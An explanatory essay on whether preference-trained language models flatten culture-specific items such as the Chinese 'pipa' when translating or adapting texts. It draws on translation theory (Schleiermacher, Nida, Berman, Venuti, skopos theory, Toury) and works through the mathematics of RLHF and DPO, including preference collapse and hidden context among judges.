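# Do preference-trained language models erase cultural particularity when they adapt content for an audience?

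## What adapting a text involves and what preference training does

Cultural adaptation means changing a text so that readers from another culture can follow it and accept it as written for them. Translators and editors have long done this work. Large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, now do a growing share of it, including translating fiction, reworking subtitles and advertisements, and rewriting documents for readers in another country. Most of these models have also gone through preference training, in which people or other AI systems compare answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they chose. These judges may tend to choose answers that read smoothly and look familiar. If they do, the training could push adapted texts toward dominant norms and remove what belonged to the source culture. Whether this happens is an empirical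 question with several parts that are easy to confuse.

### One sentence and its translations

The Chinese sentence for "She is playing the pipa" refers to a Chinese lute that many English readers have never heard of. "Pipa" is a culture-specific item, which is a word, name, object, custom or saying whose meaning depends on knowledge of one culture. The source culture, here China's, is the one in which the text arose and which gives its references their meaning. The audience culture is the culture of the translation's readers.

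A translator can do at least five things with the word *pipa*. In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) had language models rewrite dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for Indian readers and sorted the changes using terms from the translation scholar Eirlys Davies, which also apply to *pipa*.

| What the translator does | Result | Davies's term |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the word | She is playing the pipa. | Preservation |
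| Keeps it and explains it | She is playing the pipa, a Chinese lute. | Addition |
| Generalises | She is playing a lute. | Globalisation |
| Substitutes something familiar | She is playing a banjo. | Localisation |
| Leaves it out | She is playing music. | Omission |

Davies also uses the term transformation for changing the item into something else, as when a model in the *Friends* study turned "jimmies" (ice-cream sprinkles) into tamarind chutney. Creation, another of Davies's terms, means adding a culture-specific item where the original had none.

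No option is right every time. The pipa sentence comes from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, in which Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a translation test from novels and their professional translations. They prefer "She is playing the pipa" to "She is picking at her banjo" because the banjo changes what the author meant. But for the Chinese saying "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", which names an ancient warlord, they prefer "speak of the devil" to the word-for-word rendering. They also prefer "about five kilometers" for a walk of ten li, a traditional Chinese unit, and classify that example under fidelity even though the li is gone. Each judgment is reasonable, but someone who counted every lost Chinese reference as damage would score the same translations quite differently.

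Swapping the warlord for the devil is domestication, which means adapting a text to the norms and expectations of the audience culture. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) describes the same move in models' versions of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where Japanese idioms kept the core meaning but replaced the Chinese imagery. Foreignization keeps the source culture's difference visible, even if that makes the text somewhat harder to read. It is distinct from literalness, which is closeness to the wording and structure of the source. "I very like this book", another example from Yuan and colleagues, is literal because it follows Chinese word order closely, but it doesn't show the reader anything about Chinese culture.

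Whether an item is culture-specific also depends on the reader. Singh and colleagues asked three Indian annotators to mark items in the *Friends* scripts by how foreign they would seem in India. Pizza, coffee and cricket had foreign origins but were too familiar to count. Sushi and tacos fell in the middle, and Thanksgiving and the rodeo were fully foreign. Any count of "lost" items therefore depends on a prior judgment about what the audience finds foreign.

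### What the user asked for

Translation moves a text from one language to another, and readers usually expect its objects and events to stay the same. Localisation, in the commercial sense, fits a text or product to a particular market, so dates, currencies, examples and jokes may change. Rewriting for an audience can also happen within one language, as in the *Friends* study, which was entirely in English.

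The instruction matters as much as the type of task. Singh and colleagues told their models to adapt references foreign to Indian culture but keep the characters' names and the original intent. When a model replaced Wendy's, an American burger chain, with Haldiram's, an Indian snack and restaurant chain, it was following the prompt. The same swap would need another explanation if the prompt had asked only for a translation.

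A plain request to translate seems to produce fairly conservative output. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary translations with those from two more specific prompts. One asked for text that felt natural and culturally appropriate to its readers, and the other asked the model to preserve the meaning closely and add nothing. For most models, the ordinary output was more similar to the close-meaning version. So how a model responds to "translate this" is a poor guide to how it responds to "make this work for readers in Brazil". The second request asks for some cultural change but doesn't specify how much, and Singh and colleagues note that many uses don't call for changing every item. The model's training can have the most influence when the user leaves that choice open.

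### How developers train a model

Training begins by teaching a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a base model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and eventually to gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops.

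Comparing models before and after preference training is difficult because a base model may not carry out a request to adapt a story. Researchers can prompt it with worked examples, but those examples contain cultural choices of their own.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers piece by piece. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, says in shorthand that SFT gives a model form, preference training gives it taste, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives it judgment.

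Preference training works on whole answers. A judge compares two answers to the same request and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the model moves from its reference model, the version it started from at this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model.

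Suppose a judge compares "She is playing the pipa" with "She is playing a lute" and picks the second because it reads more easily. The basic training record includes the choice but not the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. If both versions have dropped the pipa, the judge still picks one, and the record doesn't show that the pipa is missing.

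Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program that tests, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. There is no such test for whether an adaptation should have kept the pipa. Lambert describes a middle ground, in which an AI judge grades answers against written criteria. These criteria could include cultural detail if their author thought to add it.

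### Who supplies the judgments

The feedback in RLHF comes from AI models as well as people, despite the "human" in the name. Companies buy comparisons from firms that employ professional labelers, and some products show users two answers and record which they prefer. AI judges also supply many comparisons, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, and that of a judgment from a capable AI model at under a cent. A developer can also write down principles and have an AI judge apply them. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the judgments used to train the newest models comes from AI.

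Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it trained the model toward the values in a written constitution, and that it engages workers through data platforms for tasks that include "preference selection". By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new human labels in the stage it calls RLHF, where an existing open reward model generates all the rewards.

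Who the judges are could matter a good deal to how a model adapts a text that mentions a Chinese lute. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labelers and almost entirely English data among the limits of supervised instruction tuning, and a narrow labeler population among the limits of RLHF. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is consistent but more biased. That may hold for answer quality in general, but I expect it to hold less well for cultural questions, because people recruited from a few places can also share a bias, and collecting more of their judgments won't average it out.

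### Why a finished model shows every stage at once

A commercial model's behavior reflects all of these training stages, which no longer follow a clean sequence. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1 started with a round of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Its developers then trained on about 800,000 new SFT examples, built largely from the resulting model's output, and finished with reinforcement learning that mixed checkable tasks and preference rewards. Some newer recipes, such as the one for Kimi K3, which used nine specialist models, train several specialists and merge their skills into one model.

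Lambert reports that stronger models now write much of the SFT data, because their answers are better than what most human writers can supply at scale. If those stronger models have had preference training, a new model can pick up their tendencies by imitating their answers. A cultural lean that first appears at the SFT stage might therefore still come partly from the preference training of the models that wrote the data.

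Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of a closed model's training stages. Anthropic's system card reports results from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, which is sensible for judging a product but of little help in finding which stage produced a behavior. Researchers need several versions of the same model for that. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released versions from every stage, with SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.

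Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared twelve versions of open models from different training stages to find out why models invent references. The study isn't about culture, but its lesson about method applies here too. Even with a full set of versions, a change between stages doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Proving that would take an experiment that altered the reward during training.

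### The question in parts

Three effects could each explain the complaint that models erase cultural particularity. Suppose a model translates the pipa sentence for readers in Spain. If the woman now plays a Spanish guitar, the model has domesticated the text. If she plays a banjo, which belongs to neither her culture nor the reader's, the cause is default-culture pull, a drift toward the culture that a model's output reflects when the prompt doesn't indicate another, often American or Western. For American readers, either effect would produce a banjo, so a study that tests only American audiences can't distinguish them.

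Narrowing is a loss of variety across many outputs, even when each one looks suitable on its own. If a model replaced the pipas, ouds, sitars and biwas in a thousand stories with "a lute", an editor might accept any one of the stories, and only someone who read them all would notice the pattern. Narrowing can also occur without domestication. For example, a model could keep every pipa but make all the women who play it talk alike.

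For each effect there is then the matter of cause. Preference training has several rivals:

- Pretraining data may already contain the lean. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) attributes a tilt toward English habits of discourse in OpenAI's GPT models to their mostly English training text. If a base model shows the same tilt, preference training didn't create it, though it could have made it stronger.
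- SFT teaches a model to copy particular answers, along with whatever norms their writers had. Separating it from preference training takes a version saved between the two stages.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often comes last. A comparison of the SFT version with the finished model therefore measures more than preference training.
- Decoding is the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest option, a model that gives "lute" 55% and "pipa" 45% writes "lute" every time. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their open models. That suits a ranking of translation quality, but it can't measure how varied a model's translations would otherwise be.
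- The prompt can shift the result with no change to the model. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* notes that output tends to follow the culture of the language in which the user writes the prompt. It also cites evidence that stating a purpose and an audience improves translation quality in general.

The remaining problem is deciding when a change counts as a loss. Even trained people disagree about this on single sentences. Yuan and colleagues had two professional bilingual annotators score translations for cultural adaptation, and the agreement between their rankings was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Small differences between models on such a measure may therefore be unreliable.

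How to judge an adaptation also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model translating a Chinese novel renders "pipa" as "a lute", which is less specific than the original. If a professional translator of the same novel also wrote "a lute", the model has done nothing unusual, and if the user asked for a version that a young child could follow, it has arguably done its job. If the base model wrote "a lute" just as often, preference training didn't cause the change. The case for calling the change a loss is strongest when readers can no longer recover something that mattered in the source, and neither the instruction nor the purpose of the text gave a reason to drop it.

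## What translation theory counts as a loss

Translators have disagreed about what a translation may change since long before language models existed. The same sentence can succeed under one of their theories and count as a loss under another.

### Moving the reader or moving the author

In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, a lecture of 1813, the German theologian Schleiermacher said translators can either leave the author alone and bring the reader toward the author, or leave the reader alone and bring the author toward the reader, so that a Roman historian writes as if he had been born German. Schleiermacher thought the second aim made no sense because people form their thoughts in a particular language, so nobody can know what Tacitus would have written as a German. Comedy shows the practical difficulty. When a line depends on something the audience's culture lacks, the translator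 has to cut it or invent a replacement, and the reader keeps switching between two cultures.

Schleiermacher preferred to bring the reader to the author, but he thought this method needed a flexible language and readers who already had some taste for foreign works. For a public without that taste, he recommended starting with free imitations. He also expected German to grow through contact with foreign writing, and thought Germany's mission was to gather the world's art and scholarship in its own language. The classic argument for foreignization was therefore partly about what the audience's culture could gain. Pym (1995) notes in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* that many later theories repeat the same choice between bringing the reader to the author and bringing the author to the reader.

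The American linguist Nida (1964), who worked on Bible translation, took nearly the opposite view in a chapter that Venuti (2012) reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader*. Nida distinguished formal equivalence, which stays close to the form and content of the source, from dynamic equivalence, which tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. In his letter to the Romans, for example, Paul tells his readers to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and probably adds a footnote on how people greeted each other in New Testament times. Nida cites J. B. Phillips's version, "a hearty handshake all around", as a natural rendering.

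On Nida's view, the handshake loses little because it is still a warm greeting, while on Schleiermacher's, the reader has missed a chance to learn how early Christians behaved. Nida still required a dynamic translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source, and he considered formal translations perfectly valid for some texts and audiences.

The weak point of dynamic translation is that its success is hard to judge. In *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, Nida (1964) lists three criteria, which are efficiency of communication, comprehension of the source's intent and equivalence of response. Someone who reads only the translation can judge its efficiency by how little effort it takes to read. The other two criteria require knowledge of the original and its readers, and readers such as the Christians of first-century Rome can no longer be surveyed. In practice, a test of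 equivalence can therefore end up measuring only how smoothly the translation reads.

### Berman's list of deformations

The French translator Berman (1985) thought that most of the damage in translation came from smoothness. Drawing mainly on experience with Latin American novels, Berman listed twelve "deforming tendencies" in translated prose and held that translators mostly follow them without noticing. Several are specific enough to look for in a model's output, and the table pairs Berman's examples of these with suggested checks.

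| Tendency | Example or description | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The translation settles what the original left open | Mark ambiguous passages in the source and see which ones survive |
| Expansion | The text gets longer without saying more | Compare lengths, allowing for the usual ratio between the two languages |
| Ennoblement | Rough or plain prose becomes elegant | Ask bilingual readers to compare the register of the two texts |
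| Loss of vocabulary | Roberto Arlt uses three Spanish words for "face", and a translator may use one | Count the different renderings |
| Destruction of rhythm | A French translator of Faulkner turned four punctuation marks into twenty-two | Count the marks |
| Destruction of idioms | A translator swaps Bedlam, the English asylum, for Charenton, a French one | List the source's idioms and record which images remain |
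| Flattening of mixed languages | Dialect and standard speech come out the same | Compare how different characters talk |

Only a critic who knows the book well can identify other items on the list, such as the loss of a word's sound and texture or of a hidden network of recurring words.

Berman's argument about idioms conflicts with some current ways of scoring models. A character in Conrad's novel *Typhoon* doesn't "care a tinker's curse", and André Gide's French version kept the tinker. French has familiar equivalents, but Berman called substituting them ethnocentric, even where the meaning is identical. One substitution does little harm, but a novel could contain thousands, which would leave Conrad's sailors thinking in French images. Berman also believed that readers can recognise an unfamiliar proverb as a proverb. If so, English readers could cope with "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao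 arrives", and replacing it with "speak of the devil", as Yuan and colleagues preferred, would be a loss.

According to Berman, keeping things foreign can also deform a text. Translators exoticize when they italicize vernacular words that the original didn't, or add local color to match a stereotype, as Berman thought J. C. Mardrus did in an "over-Arabizing" *Thousand and One Nights*. A model that kept the pipa but surrounded it with lanterns and bamboo that weren't in the source would be doing something similar. A metric based on the number of Chinese references wouldn't detect this distortion, and could even give the adaptation a higher score for it.

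Berman meant the list for novels and essays, which he set apart from technical and advertising texts, where the wording is mostly a means to an end. He also conceded that every translation makes some things more explicit. Clarification in a model's output therefore shows little until someone compares how much the model clarifies with how much human translators do when working from the same source.

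### Venuti's case against fluency

Lawrence Venuti brought this argument into English and made it political. *The Translator's Invisibility*, Venuti's 1995 history of translation into English, opens with the translator Norman Shapiro comparing a good translation to a pane of glass, which people notice only when it has scratches or bubbles. By "invisibility" Venuti means both the illusion, created by fluent prose, that the reader is looking straight at the foreign author, and the long-standing habit among readers in Britain and the United States of judging translations by whether they create that illusion. Fluency hides the fact that the translator has interpreted the text, largely in line with English-language values.

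A second kind of loss is closer to narrowing than to domestication. NPTEL's *Role of the Translator*, part of an Indian university course, reports a warning by the British translator J. M. Cohen, as quoted by Venuti. Cohen wrote that translators who concentrate on prose meaning and neglect form risk reducing individual styles to "a plain prose uniformity". The course adds that English readers know Tolstoy's themes but not what distinguished his language. This loss can occur even when a translator keeps every cultural detail, such as the samovars in *Anna Karenina*.

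Maria Tymoczko complained that Venuti never gave firm criteria for deciding whether a translation is foreignizing. Mona Baker argued that "domesticating" and "foreignizing" reduce a wide range of positions to two, since a translator may shift between positions within one text. For example, a translator might keep a foreign food but modernize the slang of the person eating it, and it isn't obvious which term applies to the result.

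Venuti replies that domestication and foreignization were never meant as two separate categories. Munday (2016) explains in *Introducing Translation Studies* that they mark points on a continuum and describe ethical attitudes toward a foreign text, while "fluency" and "resistancy" describe features of the wording. Venuti (2008), in the second edition of *The Translator's Invisibility*, adds that all these labels depend on how a translation relates to the values dominant in the audience culture at a given time. This answers the charge of crude opposition but makes Tymoczko's problem worse, because nobody can assign a label from a sentence alone if it depends on a whole cultural situation. Studies that count "foreignized" items measure something simpler, namely whether the source culture's difference is still visible.

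That simpler sense also differs from Venuti's in its aim. In *Translation as cultural politics*, Venuti (2009) recommends foreignizing to disrupt dominant values among the audience, not to preserve the source text as such. He admits that this approach does its own ethnocentric violence to the original. This partly answers the complaint that foreignization exoticizes, since Venuti never promised an undistorted view of the source, but it won't satisfy someone whose main concern is what happens to the Chinese novel.

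Another complaint is that foreignization serves an elite. *A Critical Evaluation of Venuti's Domestication and Foreignization Theory of Translation* (2019) describes it as a method that ignores how much the reader is likely to understand, and Schleiermacher's ideal reader was a connoisseur. Venuti's answer is partly practical. Venuti translated the nineteenth-century Italian writer Iginio Ugo Tarchetti using a mix of archaic words and modern American slang, so the disruption came partly from popular speech. According to Munday, some reviewers appreciated this and others attacked it for not being fluent, which suggests that the effect was real.

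The objection most relevant to language models concerns smaller languages. An essay in the magazine Empty Mirror says the debate about the translator's invisibility is almost entirely about translation into English. *Venuti's Visibility*, a sympathetic review by Pym, credits Venuti with starting a debate about the politics of English-language translation, but objects that translators into other languages write fluently too. Michael Cronin, writing about Irish, went further and argued that in a minority language under pressure from English, fluent translation may help the language survive, while letting more English show through may do the opposite.

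Venuti's definition can accommodate this point. If foreignizing means working against the values that dominate the audience culture, then idiomatic Irish may be the disruptive choice in an Irish text full of English phrasing. But accepting this changes what counts as a loss. When a model adapts an American story into Irish and replaces American references with local ones, the source culture loses some visibility, but the audience culture may gain something it needs. Adapting an Irish story for American readers in the same way has no such benefit to offset the loss.

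### Literal wording and foreign images

The theorists don't agree about literalness either. Berman (1985) based an ethics of translation on close adherence to the source text. Schleiermacher wanted readers to sense a foreign language behind the translation, but thought that following the original's phrases was too easy a way to do this, because the clumsiest schoolboy could do it as well as the best translator.

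Chinese neighbors have traditionally greeted each other with a phrase that literally means "Have you eaten?", much as English speakers use "How are you?" If a character in a novel calls it across a courtyard at four in the afternoon, the literal translation reads as natural English, so the reader takes it for a question about food, perhaps an invitation. The reader misses the custom even though the translator has kept every word. A freer version could read, "'Eaten yet?' she called, which was how people on our street said hello." This adds a clause and changes the rhythm, but it shows the reader the custom.

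The saying about Cao Cao works the same way. "Mention Cao Cao and the old warlord is at your door" departs from the Chinese wording but keeps the Chinese image, while "Speak of the devil" departs from both. Any measure based on closeness of wording would penalize both versions for the same reason, even though only the second loses the image, and it would score the literal greeting highly.

In *Thick translation*, the philosopher Appiah (1993) discusses an English translation of proverbs in the Ghanaian language Twi and argues that getting a proverb's literal meaning right is hardly even a first step toward understanding it. A reader also has to know when people use the proverb, to whom, and what they do by using it. Thick translation supplies that context through notes and glosses, which suit a classroom or scholarly edition better than subtitles or an advertisement. Appiah also argues that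 a literary translation should relate to its audience's literary conventions roughly as the original did to those of its own audience, a standard that doesn't depend on notes. By that test, a translator who turns a stylistically odd Chinese novel into an ordinary English one has lost something, even if the translation keeps every reference to instruments and warlords.

### When the user asks for domestication

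A user who asks for domestication seems to have no grounds to complain about getting it. The best support for this argument is skopos theory (*skopos* is Greek for purpose), which the German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer developed from the late 1970s. In an essay in Venuti's anthology, Vermeer argues that a translation's purpose determines the right method, so a source text has no single best translation.

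Vermeer gives the example of a French will that can be translated properly in two ways, depending on what the translation is for. Wet ink has left small blots on the will, and one mark could be either a blot or an apostrophe. Depending on which it is, two nephews inherit either 200,000 or 100,000 francs each. If the translation is for a German court, the translator should keep the French ambiguity and explain it in a note, because the judge has to rule on it. If the will is a minor incident in a novel, a note would interrupt the story, so the translator can instead invent a similar ambiguity in the new language, such as a doubtful comma in a sum of money.

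Under this theory, replacing Wendy's with Haldiram's in the study by Singh and colleagues was correct. The argument holds for that swap, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

A purpose justifies only the changes that serve it. Making a restaurant familiar helps an Indian reader follow the scene. But if the model also made a daughter more obedient to her parents because the new setting was India, it would be applying a stereotype, which the request doesn't cover. A request for a version for Spanish readers doesn't cover the banjo either. That pull toward a default culture is as clearly a fault under skopos theory as it would be for Berman, and perhaps less open to dispute.

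Vermeer also argues that translators should negotiate the commission and propose changes to it, because clients may misjudge how the audience will receive a text. Somebody who types a one-line request into a chatbot usually hasn't negotiated anything, so the model has to guess the purpose, and the result reflects that guess at least as much as the user's wishes. An unspecified request does not imply a request for domestication, since Vermeer says explicitly that the theory allows adaptation to the audience's culture without requiring it, and that a deliberately foreign translation is just as legitimate.

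People who never see the prompt can also have a stake in the text. Christiane Nord, a later theorist in the same school, added a principle of loyalty, under which a translator has obligations to the source author as well as to the client and the readers. If a publisher asks for a version of a Māori novel with the Māori words removed, a translator who complies has fulfilled the commission but may still have wronged the novelist.

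Finally, skopos theory provides a standard for individual commissions. If each adaptation suits the user who asked for it, none counts as a loss under the theory, even if the adaptations are all alike. Counting that narrowing as a loss requires a separate standard.

### What human translators tend to do anyway

Unlike the theorists so far, who mostly say what translators should do, the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury tried to predict their behavior. *Descriptive Translation Studies* (Toury, 2012) proposes two probabilistic laws. Both matter here because a habit that models share with human translators is not evidence of a defect peculiar to trained models.

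Toury's law of growing standardization holds that translation tends to replace items that have a special role in the source text with stock items of the target language or culture. In *The Great Gatsby* a lawn runs up from the beach, jumps over sundials and reaches the house, "drifting up the side in bright vines". Translators into German, French and Hebrew independently chose expressions more commonly used for lawns or vines. The Hebrew version simply uses the word for "climb". Toury also cites an English paragraph about a man called Rocky getting up from a mat, which could describe either a wrestler or a prisoner. Two German versions by advanced translation students each kept only one of these readings.

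Toury's law of interference describes the opposite tendency, for features of the source text to carry over into the translation unless the translator works to keep them out. For example, "I very like this book" shows interference from Chinese. Interference is less visible when a translator overuses a normal construction because it is common in the source language.

When a Chinese story is translated into English, standardization predicts "a lute" and interference predicts Chinese sentence structure. Both can happen at once. Pym, in *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, gives the example of translation memories, programs that store past translations and offer them for reuse. Translators who use them produce more consistent terminology and syntax closer to the source. Pym suggests that both habits come from avoiding risk. A translator in doubt can write what sounds normal, or can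 follow the source and let its author take the blame. If so, neither habit is a fixed law, because their strength depends on whether anyone rewards translators for taking chances.

Toury attaches social conditions to both laws. Standardization is stronger where translation is marginal in the audience culture. People tolerate interference more when it comes from a prestigious language, especially if their own is less powerful. Pym sees this today when companies localize technology into smaller languages.

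These conditions make default-culture pull harder to detect. If a model translates an American article into Swahili and the result has American turns of phrase, they could reflect the model's default culture or ordinary interference from the English source. A better test would start from a Korean article. Any American touches in the Swahili can't have come from that source text, though they could still have come from the model's training data.

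Standardization causes a similar difficulty. A base model is trained on many human translations, and if human translators have been replacing unusual images such as "lawns that drift" with conventional ones such as "vines that climb", the model can learn to do the same before preference training. The preference-trained model's output should therefore be compared with the base model's and with human translations of the same text.

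That comparison has to include the source texts. Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker found that translated English uses the optional "that", as in "she said that she would come", more often than English originals do, which they attribute to a tendency to make things explicit. Pym objects that many other languages require the equivalent word, so the extra "that" may be interference from the source language. A study that looks only at English texts can't show which explanation is right. A study that measured how bland a model's English was without checking what it had translated would have the same problem.

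### Criteria for calling a change a loss

No single theory settles the matter, but together they supply questions that a reader could ask about a particular change.

- What did the item do in the source text? If a character inherits a pipa from her mother and plays it in the last scene, replacing it damages the story. If it is one of six instruments in a crowded tavern, much less depends on it.
- Can a reader still get back to it? "A pipa" without any explanation may puzzle people, but they can look it up. "A lute" gives them nothing to look up and no sign that anything is missing.
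- Did the purpose call for the change? This has to be the purpose the user stated or the occasion clearly implied, and each change needs its own justification. A request for simpler vocabulary is no reason to move the story to another country.
- Was there a better option at a reasonable price? "A pipa, a Chinese lute" costs three extra words. That is cheap in a novel, and possibly too much in a subtitle that is on the screen for two seconds.
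- Where did the replacement come from? A replacement from the audience culture can at least help the reader. One from a third culture is much harder to defend, unless the audience knows it better than anything of its own.
- Does the text make up for the change elsewhere? A translator who drops one image may restore another later. Toury warns against assuming this whenever something disappears and something new turns up. In a Hebrew translation of a poem by Baudelaire, an image of the sky as the lid of a vessel vanished and an image of a grave appeared, and Toury saw no reason to think the translator had intended a trade.

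Readers can be more confident about some cases than others. The banjo for Spanish readers fails on nearly every count. "Speak of the devil" passes on most counts in a thriller, but it would be absurd in a historical novel about Cao Cao's own family. Competent readers will disagree about many changes between these extremes, so a study that reports a single "loss rate" should at least state which of these questions its annotators answered.

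A test for narrowing should compare the range of the sources with the range of the outputs. Berman's complaint about Arlt's three words for "face" also applies to a collection of texts. If a thousand stories contain forty kinds of instrument and their adaptations contain six, the adaptations have lost variety. The comparison should cover voices and plots as well as objects, and it needs a human baseline, because adaptations by professional translators would probably also contain fewer than forty kinds.

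## How preference training could favour dominant norms

Human translators standardize too, so preference training matters here only if it makes changes such as "pipa" to "lute" more common. Under the standard mathematics of the method, training can do this by exaggerating a majority's taste or by rewarding wording simply for being familiar.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn judges' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer a score, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of a judge picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

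P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If 70% of judges prefer "She is playing a lute" to "She is playing a pipa, a Chinese lute", the formula fits that result with a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether seven judges in ten always choose the lute and the other three always choose the pipa, or every judge chooses the lute seven times in ten. The scores therefore don't show whether a minority of judges consistently prefers the pipa.

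### From scores to a trained model

The training objective adds up what the model gains from high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for leaving its reference model:

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model might write, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, then averages these values over the new model's answers. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this distance. A large β therefore keeps the new model close to the reference model, and lowering β allows it to move further away if that increases the reward.

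At the best possible mix of answers, shifting a little probability from one answer to another no longer improves the total. This happens when r(y) − β ln(trained(y)/reference(y)) has the same value for every answer y. Rearranging gives the solution:

trained(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total turns these numbers into probabilities. DPO aims at the same solution.

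With only two answers, the solution is easier to read as odds:

odds after training = odds before training × (judges' odds)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, training therefore raises the judges' odds of 7 to 3 to the tenth power.

### How a majority becomes nearly everyone

The table shows this calculation for judges who prefer the lute 70% of the time. Each entry is the share of translations in which the fully trained model writes "a lute", given how often the reference model wrote it.

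| β | Reference model writes "lute" 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 96% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.995% | 99.9% |

Only the top left entry reproduces the judges' split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the trained model is guaranteed to match the judges only when β is 1 and the reference model favours no response over another, a condition no real language model meets. They call the mismatch an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model represents the judges perfectly. In their example, a population prefers apples to oranges 70 to 30, but the model prefers them 90 to 10. A reference model that starts at 80 to 20 would produce roughly that result at β = 1.

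The bottom row shows a different problem. At β = 0.1, a value Xiao and colleagues included in their experiments, the reference model has little effect on the result. A model that started out equally likely to keep or replace the pipa would be expected to keep it less than once in a thousand stories, although three in ten judges wanted it kept. With no penalty, the model would always choose the version the majority preferred, even if that majority was only 51%.

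Always choosing the majority's preference isn't obviously a mistake. If 70% of readers want the lute, 30% want the pipa, and the model can't tell them apart, giving everyone the lute pleases 70% of them. Matching those proportions at random pleases only 58%, because many lute readers get a pipa and many pipa readers get a lute. Matching therefore needs some other justification, such as the value of variety across a whole literature or the unfairness of always disappointing the same readers. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer. Matching also wouldn't help under greedy decoding, because the model would still choose the more probable lute in every story.

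Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. This can happen even with the penalty in place if the reference model is already lopsided, because multiplying a probability near zero by an ordinary reward still gives a result near zero. If a reference model almost never writes "pipa", judges who mildly prefer it will barely change the output.

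To see how often a reference model strongly favours one answer over another, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But they suspect that length explains part of this, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more terms and so tends to be lower. Two versions of a sentence that differ in a single noun would probably be much closer in probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a reference model gives the pipa almost no probability.

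One proposed fix replaces the KL penalty with one that rewards spreading probability over many answers, which in theory makes the trained model reproduce the judges' proportions exactly. Applied directly, it led OPT-1.3B to write gibberish, since most possible strings of words are meaningless and the new penalty did not discourage them. The working version applies the new penalty only to answers above a probability threshold under the reference model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. This restriction matters for culture-specific items because an unusual rendering may fall below the threshold and so not be protected.

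### What pooling the judges hides

The calculation so far applies the 70% figure to the judges as a single group. In practice, a developer pools choices from people with different backgrounds and usually trains the reward model without data on who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data.

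One example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and find it slightly annoying to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, so the low-income minority is less likely to see information that may decide whether they can afford college.

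Preference training could favour replacing "pipa" with "lute" even when the change does more harm than good. Suppose eight out of ten judges find "lute" slightly easier and gain one point each from the change. The other two grew up with the instrument and would lose ten points each if it disappeared. The change would then bring a total gain of 8 points and a total loss of 20. But a comparison records only which version a judge picked, not how much the judge cared, so the data would show an 80% majority for "lute".

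Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the fitted scores rank the answers correctly if the hidden differences between judges amount to random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Cultural background probably doesn't work like this, since it affects opinions of the pipa sentence much more than opinions of a sentence about the weather.

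However, pooled scores don't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, judges prefer it to each of the others. Suppose 60% of judges rank "a lute" first, "a pipa, a Chinese lute" second and "a pipa" last, while the other 40% rank "a pipa, a Chinese lute" first, "a pipa" second and "a lute" last. "A pipa, a Chinese lute" gets the highest score, even though most judges prefer "a lute".

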